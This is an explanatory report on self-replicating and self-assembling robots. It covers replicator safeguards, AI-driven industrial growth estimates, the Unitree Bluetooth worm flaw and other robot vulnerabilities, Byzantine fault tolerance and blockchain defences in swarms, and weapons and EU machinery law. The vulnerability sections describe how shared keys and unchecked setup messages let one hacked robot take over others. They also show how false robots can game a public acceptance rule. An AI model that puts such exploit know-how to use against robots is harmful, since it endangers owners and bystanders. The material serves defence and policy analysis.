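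Some of Freitas's own cases leave much less time. In one, airborne machines that take carbon from the air and run on sunlight could go from blocking 1% of the light to blocking nearly all of it in about three and a half hours. Growth would then slow, because the machines would shade one another. Better dust monitors might detect them much earlier, but the defence Freitas proposes, a fleet of flying nanorobots with nets, is as hypothetical as the attack.

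Bill Joy, a computer scientist whose warnings about self-replicating technology had prompted much of this debate, objected in late 2000 to the idea of such a defensive shield. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* replies that trying to block research would be more dangerous, because it would fail and mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences. That argument assumes the technology is coming anyway, so it is less persuasive for a machine that nobody has shown can be built.

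Freitas's most relevant warning for infrastructure protection is that the highest near-term risk might come from a replicator that consumes one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. It would be simpler than a machine that had to digest every kind of living thing, and traffic would spread it along the roads. Regular inspection and decontamination might stop it. Even this simpler machine would have to make all its own parts from what it consumed, which no existing robot can do.

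Freitas considered it highly unlikely that a machine able to consume the whole biosphere would arise solely by accident, because designing one would take long, deliberate effort. He still recommended an immediate international moratorium on physical experiments with machines that forage and copy themselves, though simulations would remain legal. He also recommended satellite monitoring for unexplained heat and research into defences.

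### Why a factory does not need free-living replicators

*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, argues that even very rapid manufacturing does not require machines that find their own energy and copy themselves in the wild. Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) describes their alternative as a hierarchy of specialised tools, in which small tools make larger ones and the complete set can make another set. A tool taken out of the factory would be inert, like a light bulb out of its socket.

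Jacobstein reserves the term "autonomous replicator" for a device that contains the equipment to build another like itself, the instructions for doing so, and the means to carry them out. This is close to von Neumann's complete scheme. A factory can double its capacity without containing any such device. In the MIT system of 2022, no robot held the whole plan, which was stored on a central computer, and each robot received one task at a time at the feed point.

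The engineering case for free-living replicators is weak. A machine that must digest many materials, find energy and protect itself from the weather will be more complicated than one that takes standard parts from a feeder. A company would pay for those extra abilities only if its machines had to work where nobody could supply them, such as on another planet, though someone who wanted a weapon might want them for other reasons.

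### The Foresight safeguards

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, began to develop safety guidelines at a 1999 workshop attended by Drexler and Ralph Merkle, among others. The guidelines state that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment, and they suggest several ways to prevent this.

One safeguard is to make the machine depend on an imported part or fuel that does not exist in nature, which the guidelines call a "vitamin". Another is to broadcast the instructions from outside, so that the machine stops copying when the signal stops. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a design that combines both. Tiny robotic arms on two facing surfaces build more arms, and their number rises from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. The arms need factory-made parts, outside power and signals from a computer, and they run out of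 room once they cover both surfaces.

The Foresight Institute's guidelines also discourage evolution. They recommend that developers program expiry dates into their machines and keep records of copying. A copying error might disable the expiry date in one machine. That machine would last longer and leave more copies than the others, all with the same fault, until most of the population had no working expiry date. To prevent this, the guidelines recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any error in copying it turns the whole blueprint into nonsense.

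The MIT and Columbia robots already meet the main conditions, although they were not designed around these guidelines. They need manufactured modules, and they receive commands from a computer or an operator. The need for modules is the stronger protection, because an intruder who took over the computer could replace the commands but could not get the robots to make a motor.

### Factories that build robots and robots that build factories

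An industrial system could become able to copy itself even if no single machine in it could. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) examine this possibility in *The industrial explosion*, an analysis for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect growth to speed up in three stages once AI can do most mental work.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. *The industrial explosion* estimates that workers could become about twice as productive, that better-run organisations could triple output, and that a move into manual jobs could double the workforce, for a total increase of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build factories that make more robots. The third stage is nanotechnology.

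*The industrial explosion* estimates that with current physical technology and full automation of mental work, the robots and factories of the second stage could double about once a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. At that rate, the number of robots would roughly triple in ten years, compared with a 1,024-fold increase if it doubled every year.

A second Forethought estimate also gives a doubling time of roughly a year. It uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce its equipment if labour were free. Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth* gives this figure even under cautious assumptions and heavy regulation. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every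 week, as well as the limits natural resources would impose.

The estimates of annual growth deserve more weight than the weekly figure because they start from existing technology and industry. But both assume that machines can do the work, so their agreement is little evidence of when or whether that will happen. The second stage needs robots that can mine ore, lay cables, repair one another and run a chip factory. Industrial robots have long helped to make other robots, but people still maintain the production lines and obtain the parts. The robots in copying experiments up to late 2026 were even less independent, since they joined finished modules with people close at hand.

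If robots did learn to do all that work, the usual safeguards against runaway copying would be much less effective. Each machine would still depend on parts made elsewhere, but other automated factories in the same system would make them, so the system as a whole would no longer need chips and motors from outside. But a network of mines, power stations and factories is large, fixed in place and easy to see. Finding it would not require dust monitors, and cutting its power or transport would stop much of it.

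The main danger would then be an owner who chose not to stop the copying. Forethought's researchers argue that competition makes it hard for any country to hold back, because industrial output contributes directly to military power. They also ask whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, and whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage. Technical safeguards against malfunction would not restrain a government that chose to keep expanding, because its robots could be obeying it perfectly.

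### Which safeguards a hostile builder could drop

| Safeguard | What it rests on | Could a hostile builder drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of heat, energy and raw materials | Physical law and the environment | No, but more efficient machines would loosen them |
| Parts the robot cannot make, such as chips and motors | Present technology | Only by controlling the factories that make them |
| An artificial "vitamin" | Design | Yes, by switching to a common material if one will work |
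| Broadcast instructions | Design | Yes, by storing them on board or imitating the transmitter |
| Expiry dates and limits on numbers | Software | Yes |
| Encryption to prevent evolution | Software | Yes, but errors could then escape the builder's control too |

Jacobstein admits that a determined and sophisticated adversary could get round most guidelines and built-in controls. Design safeguards are still worthwhile because they protect against accidents by responsible builders, who will probably make most of these machines. They offer little protection against someone who sets out to build a weapon from scratch.

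The Foresight Institute points out that a treaty ban obeyed by 99.99% of developers would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01%. Jacobstein notes that limits on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well partly because the necessary materials are scarce, whereas future nanomachines could use carbon, which is everywhere. Limits are more promising for today's robots, which need factory-made motors, batteries and chips, because a large order for these parts is easier to notice than a supply of carbon.

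An attacker could still misuse a legitimate copying system without removing its physical limits. In the worked example, an intruder who changed the target from seven doublings to eight would use up another 6,400 blocks and delay the structure. Keeping the total stock small would limit the damage. So would a mechanical lock on the feeder that a person has to open for each new batch of robot modules, because the central computer could not override the lock.

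## How a group of robots can be taken over: the Unitree security flaw

Hostile software can spread through robots that already exist, while a robot that copies itself needs a motor and a chip for every copy. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could let one hacked robot take over others nearby by short-range radio. Unitree's robots don't assemble themselves, but the flaw was in the function that accepts unknown devices, which self-assembling machines depend on. Experiments with up to 24 real robots show that a group can limit the harm from a minority of members that send false information, but this protection is of little use if a shared flaw gives an attacker control of the whole group.

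### What the researchers found

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published the flaw on 20 September 2025. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from a hacker group that publishes vulnerabilities, also credits Konstantin Severov. The flaw affected Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and its humanoid G1 and H1, and let an intruder within Bluetooth range take complete control of the robot's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, as far as the magazine knows.

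A new owner uses Bluetooth to connect the robot to Wi-Fi. Unitree made two common design errors in this setup function. It built the same secret key into every robot, so anyone who extracted the key from one could get into all of them. The software also didn't check the information it received, so an intruder could pass off commands as ordinary settings.

A hacked robot has the same kind of radio as the robots it could attack, so it can search for them and repeat the attack without human help. Software that spreads this way is called a worm. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker might end up with "an army of robots", although the demonstration he and Finisterre published only restarted one. AHA! imagines an attacker who takes over a robot at a bomb or hostage scene and then walks it towards other robots. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the record from Spain's cybersecurity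 agency, robots with different bodies had the same flaw because all Unitree models use software derived from the same code.

How widely a worm spreads depends on how closely together the robots work. If a hacked robot comes within range of m vulnerable robots and takes over each with probability p, the number of hacked robots grows if mp is greater than 1. A hacked robot that rarely meets others of its kind will infect few or none. If each robot meets 20 others and the attack works 90% of the time, mp is 18, and the owner would have to fix more than 1 − 1/18, or about 94%, of the robots to stop the worm from growing.

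### How Unitree responded

The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company told them on 20 July that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying that month. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates had not removed the flaw, and its notice records no later fix.

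In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth, but he admitted to IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris said they ignored his attempts to warn them.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) had reported another problem, that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They still describe its security architecture as the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics, which suggests worrying weaknesses in the rest of the industry.

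### What researchers have found since

Unitree opened a security response centre in November 2025. Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, praises its staff for responding promptly to two further flaws in the Go2. Unitree released patches in February 2026, but will probably leave one flaw unpatched in the education version. At a December 2025 congress of the German hacker association CCC, three other researchers presented a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that allowed them to take over any G1 connected to the internet.

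A more basic weakness is in Unitree's software updates. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) reports that the company encrypts its update files in a way that others can reproduce, so a robot can't distinguish Unitree's software from an altered version. As of 26 February, the problem appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products, according to the US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2026). At that time, no one had publicly documented a way to install an altered update on a robot without its owner's knowledge.

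The best evidence that control can spread between robots came in August 2026, when Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack on the G1. Each robot had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service would reveal it to anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme tested the attack on only two robots in the same room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*), so nobody knows how far it would spread through a warehouse.

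Unitree added the ownership check in July, before the attack became public. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that the underlying Bluetooth flaws were still unfixed when Laflamme published. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a 1 September update is said to block the attack, although Laflamme has not checked it.

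Other manufacturers have similar problems. The same article describes three flaws in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. One could let an intruder on the local network prevent the real operator from taking back control, and INCIBE had no fix to report. A new public database, with records up to 16 November 2026, contains 255 flaws specific to robots. An attacker could use 167 of them over a network without logging in or needing a user to do anything. The database has confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127.

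### Why self-assembly widens the problem

A Unitree robot needs to accept an unknown device only during setup. Requiring the owner to press a button on the robot first would prevent a worm from using setup to spread between unattended machines. A self-assembling module, however, has to accept new modules throughout its working life, often with nobody nearby. Before docking, two modules have to exchange information about where they are and which place is free, and an attacker can exploit any error in how they process those messages. An attacker can also get in through a connector that carries data, even if the radio is secure. Columbia's open magnetic connector attaches without checking anything.

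Interchangeable modules usually run identical software. Running several versions would stop one flaw from affecting every unit, but each version would need its own testing and updates, and the versions would have to remain compatible with one another.

An enemy can also pick up a stray module, alter it and leave it where the machine will find it. A machine that repairs itself from loose modules may actively collect the altered one, whereas an ordinary robot group might never take back a lost member. A captured module is especially dangerous because an enemy with time and tools can read the secrets stored in it as well as change its software.

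Takeover can also have more immediate physical effects in a joined machine than in separate robots. A hacked scout can falsely report that a road is empty or drive into somebody, but a hacked module in a bridge can let go while people are crossing. In a system like the Pennsylvania boats, where a central planner commands all the modules, an intruder who took over the planner wouldn't need to infect them one by one.

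### False reports and fake identities

*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) uses "Byzantine robot" for any robot that behaves in an unintended or inconsistent way, whatever the cause (a dusty sensor or a hacker, for example). Such a robot may appear to work properly to some neighbours but not to others, so it is harder to detect than a robot that has stopped completely.

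Many robot groups agree on a measurement by repeatedly averaging their own value with their neighbours'. One robot that never changes its value can defeat this method. Suppose three robots measure the proportion of white tiles on a floor. Two start at the correct figure of 25%, while the third always reports zero. If the first two average all three values each round, their estimate falls by a third each time, to 16.7%, 11.1%, 7.4% and so on. After ten rounds it is below half a percent, so all three robots nearly agree on a wrong figure.

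A common defence is to discard the F highest and F lowest values before averaging. It works only if at most F values are false, and the designer has to choose F in advance. Strobel and colleagues point out that this requires knowing how the robots are connected, which changes as they move.

An intruder can also create fake identities to gain more influence than one robot should have, which is called a Sybil attack. Discarding two extreme values does not protect the group against a robot that sends the same false value under five identities.

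### How many false members a group can tolerate

The computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease worked out the classic limit around 1980. They imagined Byzantine generals who have to agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors. Without signatures, n members can guarantee agreement despite f false ones only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

Four robots can therefore tolerate one false member, and ten can tolerate three. Nine can tolerate only two.

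Three robots can't reliably agree on a plan if even one of them sends false messages. Suppose robot C tells A to join the structure and B to stay away. When A and B compare messages, each reports the opposite order. Neither can determine whether C sent conflicting orders or the other robot is misreporting what C sent.

Adding a fourth robot solves this problem. One robot sends an order to the other three, and each of them tells the other two what it received. Each of the three then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If the sender is reliable, at most one of the others is unreliable, so each reliable robot has at least two correct versions and follows the correct order. If the sender is unreliable, the other three are reliable, so they all compare the same three versions and reach the same decision.

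The formula assumes that each robot can contact every other directly and that messages arrive within a known time. If the robots can also sign their messages so that nobody can forge them, C's two conflicting orders would prove that C was false. The reliable members can then agree despite any number of false ones. But if messages may be delayed for an unknown time, the 3f + 1 limit applies even with signatures. Unknown delays are the more realistic assumption for robots that lose contact behind buildings or, in military groups, because of jamming.

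The shape of a self-assembled machine can make agreement harder. When robots have to relay unsigned messages for one another, agreement also requires at least 2f + 1 separate routes between any two of them. A snake of modules that communicate only through their joints has one route, so one false module in the middle can change every message it relays, no matter how long the snake is. Signatures would expose the changes, but the module could still block the messages.

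The limit is also much less reassuring if the robots share their software. Suppose each of ten robots has a 5% chance of being false. If the causes are independent, the chance that more than three are false is about 0.1%. If all ten share one flaw, and there is a 5% chance that an attacker has found it, the chance of losing all ten is 5%, about 50 times higher.

Fake identities also weaken the guarantee. If one false robot among ten invents three others, the group appears to have 13 members, four of them false, which is the most that 13 can tolerate. If it invents a fourth, five of the 14 apparent members are false, and tolerating five would take at least 16 members. A machine whose modules are physically joined could reduce this risk by allowing one vote per occupied connector, since a fake identity has no body to attach. But false modules could still confirm one another's reports of neighbours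 that don't exist.

### Making false reports expensive

Strobel and colleagues proposed that robots record their reports in a blockchain, a ledger that every robot stores and no single robot can rewrite. Each robot signs its entries with a private key, so another robot cannot send a report in its name. All the robots run the same small program, called a smart contract, on the ledger's contents. The researchers' 2020 study used simulations, and a later one tested the approach on real robots.

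Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, had 24 small wheeled robots estimate the proportion of white tiles in an arena 1.9 metres square. The robots wandered at random and could communicate over only 10 cm. The ledger made them pay to take part:

1. Every robot receives digital tokens, at intervals that grow longer over time.
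2. A robot has to put down tokens as a deposit to submit an estimate.
3. The smart contract compares the estimate with the group's current average.
4. A robot whose estimate is close enough earns tokens, while one whose estimate is too far away earns nothing.

A robot that keeps sending false estimates soon runs out of tokens, and the group no longer receives its reports. A fake identity would also need tokens to influence the result.

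The true proportion of white tiles was 25%, and the false robots always reported zero. With nine false robots out of 24, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 when there were none. A plain average of nine zeros and fifteen correct reports would be 15.6%, an error of 9.4 points. The team ran each condition five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation, with similar results. The group took longer to reach a result when it included more false robots.

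Nine false members is more than the seven that the classic limit allows in a group of 24, but the result doesn't contradict that limit, because the robots signed their entries and needed only an approximate estimate. The study also concentrated on false reports rather than every kind of attack. The ledger works only if a majority of a preselected list of robots agrees on its contents. If jamming splits the group in half, neither half has a majority and the ledger stops.

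### Groups that admit newcomers

The 2023 method relied on fixed membership, which a self-assembling machine doesn't have if it accepts new modules. Two later projects from the same line of research move beyond a closed group. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) proposes using robot swarms to reach agreements for blockchains. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) lets robots join and leave during the task and shows how this can defeat the earlier method.

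The smart contract in the 2023 system accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the group's average. Everyone could read that rule, so a false robot could report a value 9 points below the average, keep its tokens and gradually pull the result down. When half of the original robots were false, they dragged the average towards zero, and the method then rejected correct reports from newcomers as outliers.

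Zakir and colleagues replace the public rule with a vote. About every eight minutes, each voting robot uses its own method to list suspicious members, and the group removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. False robots can't read the others' methods, so they can't adjust their reports to match. Newcomers can't vote until they have supplied a set number of acceptable estimates. The system admits new robots only when it removes others, so an attacker can't flood it with fake identities.

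In the hardest test, the researchers added false robots to a healthy group of 12 simulated robots, then added two more each time the group removed one. When newcomers could vote after giving one acceptable estimate, the false robots voted out all the reliable ones. When newcomers had to give ten acceptable estimates first, false robots reached 80% of the group, but fell below a third during the last 15 minutes, after the researchers stopped adding them. The researchers ran each simulated condition ten times. They also ran each of four versions once with eight real robots, and the group's size changed in a broadly similar way.

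The result supports making newcomers wait before they vote, but this is far from secure against a determined attacker. A captured robot could send ten correct reports before it misbehaves. The system also removed reliable robots by mistake, especially when the false robots' reports stayed close to the average. In a bridge, each such mistake might remove a working part.

A module voted out of a ledger is still in the structure, where it may be holding up its neighbours. Another machine may have to support the load before anyone can remove it. Eight minutes between votes is acceptable when the robots are counting tiles, but a hacked module can open its latch in a second. A load-bearing joint, such as one in an ARMADAS structure, therefore needs a lock that no vote can override.

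### What small, cheap modules can afford

A ledger is too demanding for the simplest modules. Strobel and colleagues (2020) estimate that each entry takes about 150 bytes and that robots need to exchange a few kilobytes a second. The ledgers in their simulations averaged 6.8 megabytes, more than 200 times the 32 kilobytes of program memory in a Kilobot. Their later experiments used robots that each carried a Raspberry Pi, a small general-purpose computer.

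Signed software is much cheaper and should be the minimum. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the module runs only software whose signature it can verify with the matching public key. AHA! recommends this for Unitree. Extracting the public key from a captured module would not help an attacker, because that key can only check signatures. Signing doesn't remove flaws from the genuine software, though, and a thief who obtained the manufacturer's private key could take over every unit.

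Each module should also have its own identity, so that extracting the key from one does not give access to the rest. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot robots, which each have a separate key, with Unitree's robots, which shared credentials across the fleet. A separate identity is not enough if it carries too much authority. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Shark's robot vacuums each had a digital certificate, but that a researcher could use the one from his own vacuum to command another. A module's certificate should therefore let it request a place in the structure and report its condition, but not command its neighbours.

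The price of the hardware is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If a chip that protects a module's key costs $2, it would add about 1% to the cost of a Columbia Truss Link's materials, and $29,000 in total to the 14,500 container boats that DARPA envisaged. Computing time could be a bigger problem. A simple processor that needs one second to check a signature could check a newcomer before docking, but not 20 messages a second from its neighbours. Two modules can avoid this problem by checking signatures when they meet and then agreeing on a temporary shared key, which makes later checks much faster.

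A physical disconnect is the most reliable way to shut out a remote intruder, because software can't close a switch that a person has opened by hand. It is also the least suitable for large groups. At ten seconds each, one person would need nearly three hours to switch off 1,000 modules, if they were all within reach. The switch must leave the machine in a safe state. Sabouri notes that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs, and that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres a second has as much energy as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. A disconnect on a walking robot should cut the radio but leave the balance controller running. On a floating platform, it should leave the latches closed.

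Permits that expire are the best protection against a module that an enemy captures and puts back. If a module needs a new signed permit every 24 hours, a stolen one is useful to the enemy for a day at most, provided the owner notices the loss and refuses to renew its permit. The drawback is that a radio outage of more than a day would also shut out every good module. An expired module should therefore keep holding its load and refuse only new tasks, such as docking or releasing a neighbour. Each module also needs a clock that an intruder can't set back.

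Expiring permits also make it harder to repair a machine with salvaged parts, because a module may still be in good condition after its permit expires. For a bridge or a flood barrier, the owner should accept that drawback and have a person inspect any module that has been out of contact before it rejoins.

Designers can avoid much of the expense by putting fewer computers in the structure. With passive blocks like those of ARMADAS, the owner has to protect only the robots and their central computer from hacking. A saboteur could still damage a block, but the block has no computer to infect.

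## Rules for machines that change themselves: the Geneva talks, US weapons policy and EU machinery law

Regulators approve a machine in a particular form, so one that later changes form may no longer match what they approved. On 21 November 2026, the members of a UN arms convention agreed to spend two years developing possible rules on autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether those rules will be binding. The US Department of Defense already requires a new review when an autonomous weapon's software, mission or targets change substantially, but does not list a change in physical shape as a trigger. From 20 January 2027, EU law will treat a person who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, but it is unclear how the law applies to a machine that modifies itself.

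### What governments agreed in Geneva

After a week-long review conference, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The accord could be a treaty or a set of optional guidelines.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. The United States proposed five years of discussion about nonbinding guidelines, and Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026). The compromise gave treaty supporters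 a shorter timetable than the United States wanted, but did not commit governments to a treaty.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reports that by August more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate from a text that a group of government experts was preparing. But the group worked by consensus, which gives a few determined governments a great deal of influence over the wording.

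RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), which relays an investigation by The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from the draft in about 15 hours on 4 September, the last day of the experts' final session. These included requirements that autonomous weapons work predictably and reliably, and that a person check the targets AI selects before an attack. The experts adopted their report by consensus the same day, as their chair later told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations.

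The predictability requirement would have been especially hard to meet for a weapon that changes its own form. Its developers would have had to show how it behaves in every form it can take, or limit those forms.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December working document, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. The experts continued revising the document in 2026.

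This definition suits modular machines fairly well because it requires the parts to work together but not to touch. If one robot finds a target, another selects it and a third fires, the three together could count as one weapon. The definition leaves unclear whether a combination that swaps half its modules is still the same weapon. Negotiators have until 2028 to decide, and even a binding treaty would apply only to states that joined it.

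### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. This section discusses the January 2023 version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and according to RTVI no new version had appeared by the end of that month.

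The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of one model. The four vehicles at Fort Knox, which waited for an operator to approve the shot, were semi-autonomous by this definition.

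The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles or mines. DARPA's Self-Healing Minefield would therefore have been exempt, even though its mines chose their own movements. Landmine law would have governed it instead.

The directive requires weapons within its scope to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon, and a person need not approve every attack. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

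Developers also have to test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected emergent behaviour, such as the jagged crowds the Kilobots formed.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces start using them. The directive exempts some weapons, notably operator-supervised ones that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed robots against attacking equipment such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military needs. Congress requires the Pentagon to report any such waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

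### When a change requires a new review

An approved weapon needs a fresh senior review if any of five things differs so much from the approved version that it falls outside the original approval:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where it will operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures the Pentagon expects from an enemy

The list does not include physical shape, so a machine that rearranges its modules could keep its approval if its software, mission and location stay the same. Yet the new shape might matter a great deal. If the machine lowers its camera to fit under a bridge, a wall may hide civilians that it would have seen before. If it mounts a gun at the end of a long chain of modules, recoil may throw off its aim.

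The testing rules partly fill this gap. They define an "operating state" as a variable or list of variables that describes the system's status, and a "state transition matrix" as a table of how the system can pass from one state to another. After initial operational testing, the Pentagon's test director can order additional tests of each new or revised state. Changes to the matrix may require a new test of the whole system.

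If each physical configuration counts as a state, adding a few parts creates too many states to test. Two of Northwestern University's robot legs fit together in 435 ways, which gives 435 × 434 = 188,790 possible changes from one configuration to another. Five legs have about 100 billion configurations, and testing each for one minute would take around 190,000 years.

One test per configuration would prove little. To be 95% confident that a dangerous fault occurs in fewer than 1% of attacks, testers need 299 independent trials without such a fault, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing all 435 configurations of two legs this way would take about 130,000 trials. Testers therefore have to group similar configurations and test examples from each group, including the ones most likely to fail.

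The directive also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, to detect changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. A self-changing weapon would have to record its own configurations for this to work. Otherwise its owners might not learn until after an accident that it had taken an untested shape.

### What a legal review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish the result. The article doesn't specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new.

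The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews. These cover the intended acquisition, procurement or modification of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and must address the law of war. The requirement covers modifications more broadly than the senior review does, because no list of triggers limits it. But it applies to intended modifications, so it fits a change chosen by engineers better than one the machine makes to itself in the field.

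Lawyers who reviewed each module separately could approve a camera, a motor and a gun mount, each lawful on its own, that together form a machine unable to distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Reviewing every configuration is impossible for the same reason that testing every configuration is.

The practical solution is to review a range of permitted configurations and the software that chooses among them. The most important questions under the law of war are whether the weapon can be aimed at a particular military target and whether its effects can be limited as the law requires. Configurations with the same answers can share a review, even if they look different. A machine with its gun and camera on one rigid frame might have thousands of equivalent leg arrangements. Moving the camera to another robot, connected by radio, would need separate consideration because a delay could make the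 gun fire at a place the target had already left.

The review would be of little use unless the machine stayed within the permitted range. A weapon module could check the arrangement of the modules around it and block firing unless that arrangement matched an approved type. It should not rely only on reports from neighbouring modules, because a Byzantine module could report an unapproved shape as approved. For the most dangerous changes, a mechanical lock that disconnects the firing circuit would be safer.

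*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The review would then cover a robot group's shared software and communication links as well as its guns. But an update to any part of the chain might reopen the review, so armies would be tempted to define important changes narrowly.

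A recent Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones shows that pressure. According to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews will generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the necessary information. Avoiding duplicate reviews makes sense for a weapon that doesn't change, but the rule's effect on a reconfigurable weapon depends on whether "configuration" means its design on paper or the shape it has taken at the time.

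### Self-evolving machines in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, sets safety rules for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The date was originally 14 January, according to a list of corrections from the compliance firm IBF Solutions. Machines already on the market under the old directive can remain there.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that the regulation's list of machinery requiring stricter checks includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An outside body must assess these components before sale, according to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*. A flood-barrier robot that learns from experience when to stop for a person in its path might contain such a component.

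"Self-evolving" here describes a machine's behaviour rather than its body. A robot that folds, splits and rejoins under a fixed program is therefore outside the category, but a machine bolted to a factory floor may fall within it if its safety software keeps learning. The regulation's general safety requirements apply to both. Under the text adopted in 2023, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The control system of a self-evolving machine must also keep it within its defined task and movement space.

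In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the machinery rules as part of a simplification of AI law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a machine with an AI device that affects safety, such as a camera system that detects people, could have fallen under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moves machinery to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws, so that AI requirements for machines come mainly through machinery law. The builder of a self-changing robot should therefore face one safety regime instead of two overlapping ones. The change to machinery law also applies in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

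### Who is the manufacturer after a machine rebuilds itself?

Under the 2023 text, a physical or digital change is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It makes new protection necessary, either guards that require changes to the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable and strong enough.

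A person or company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machinery, including a new risk assessment.

The original manufacturer remains responsible when a robot rearranges itself as designed, because the manufacturer planned the change. It should assess the planned shapes before selling the robot, and will have to group them as a weapons tester would. If the owner adds a longer arm that could tip the robot over, and the robot needs a wider base as a result, the owner probably counts as the manufacturer.

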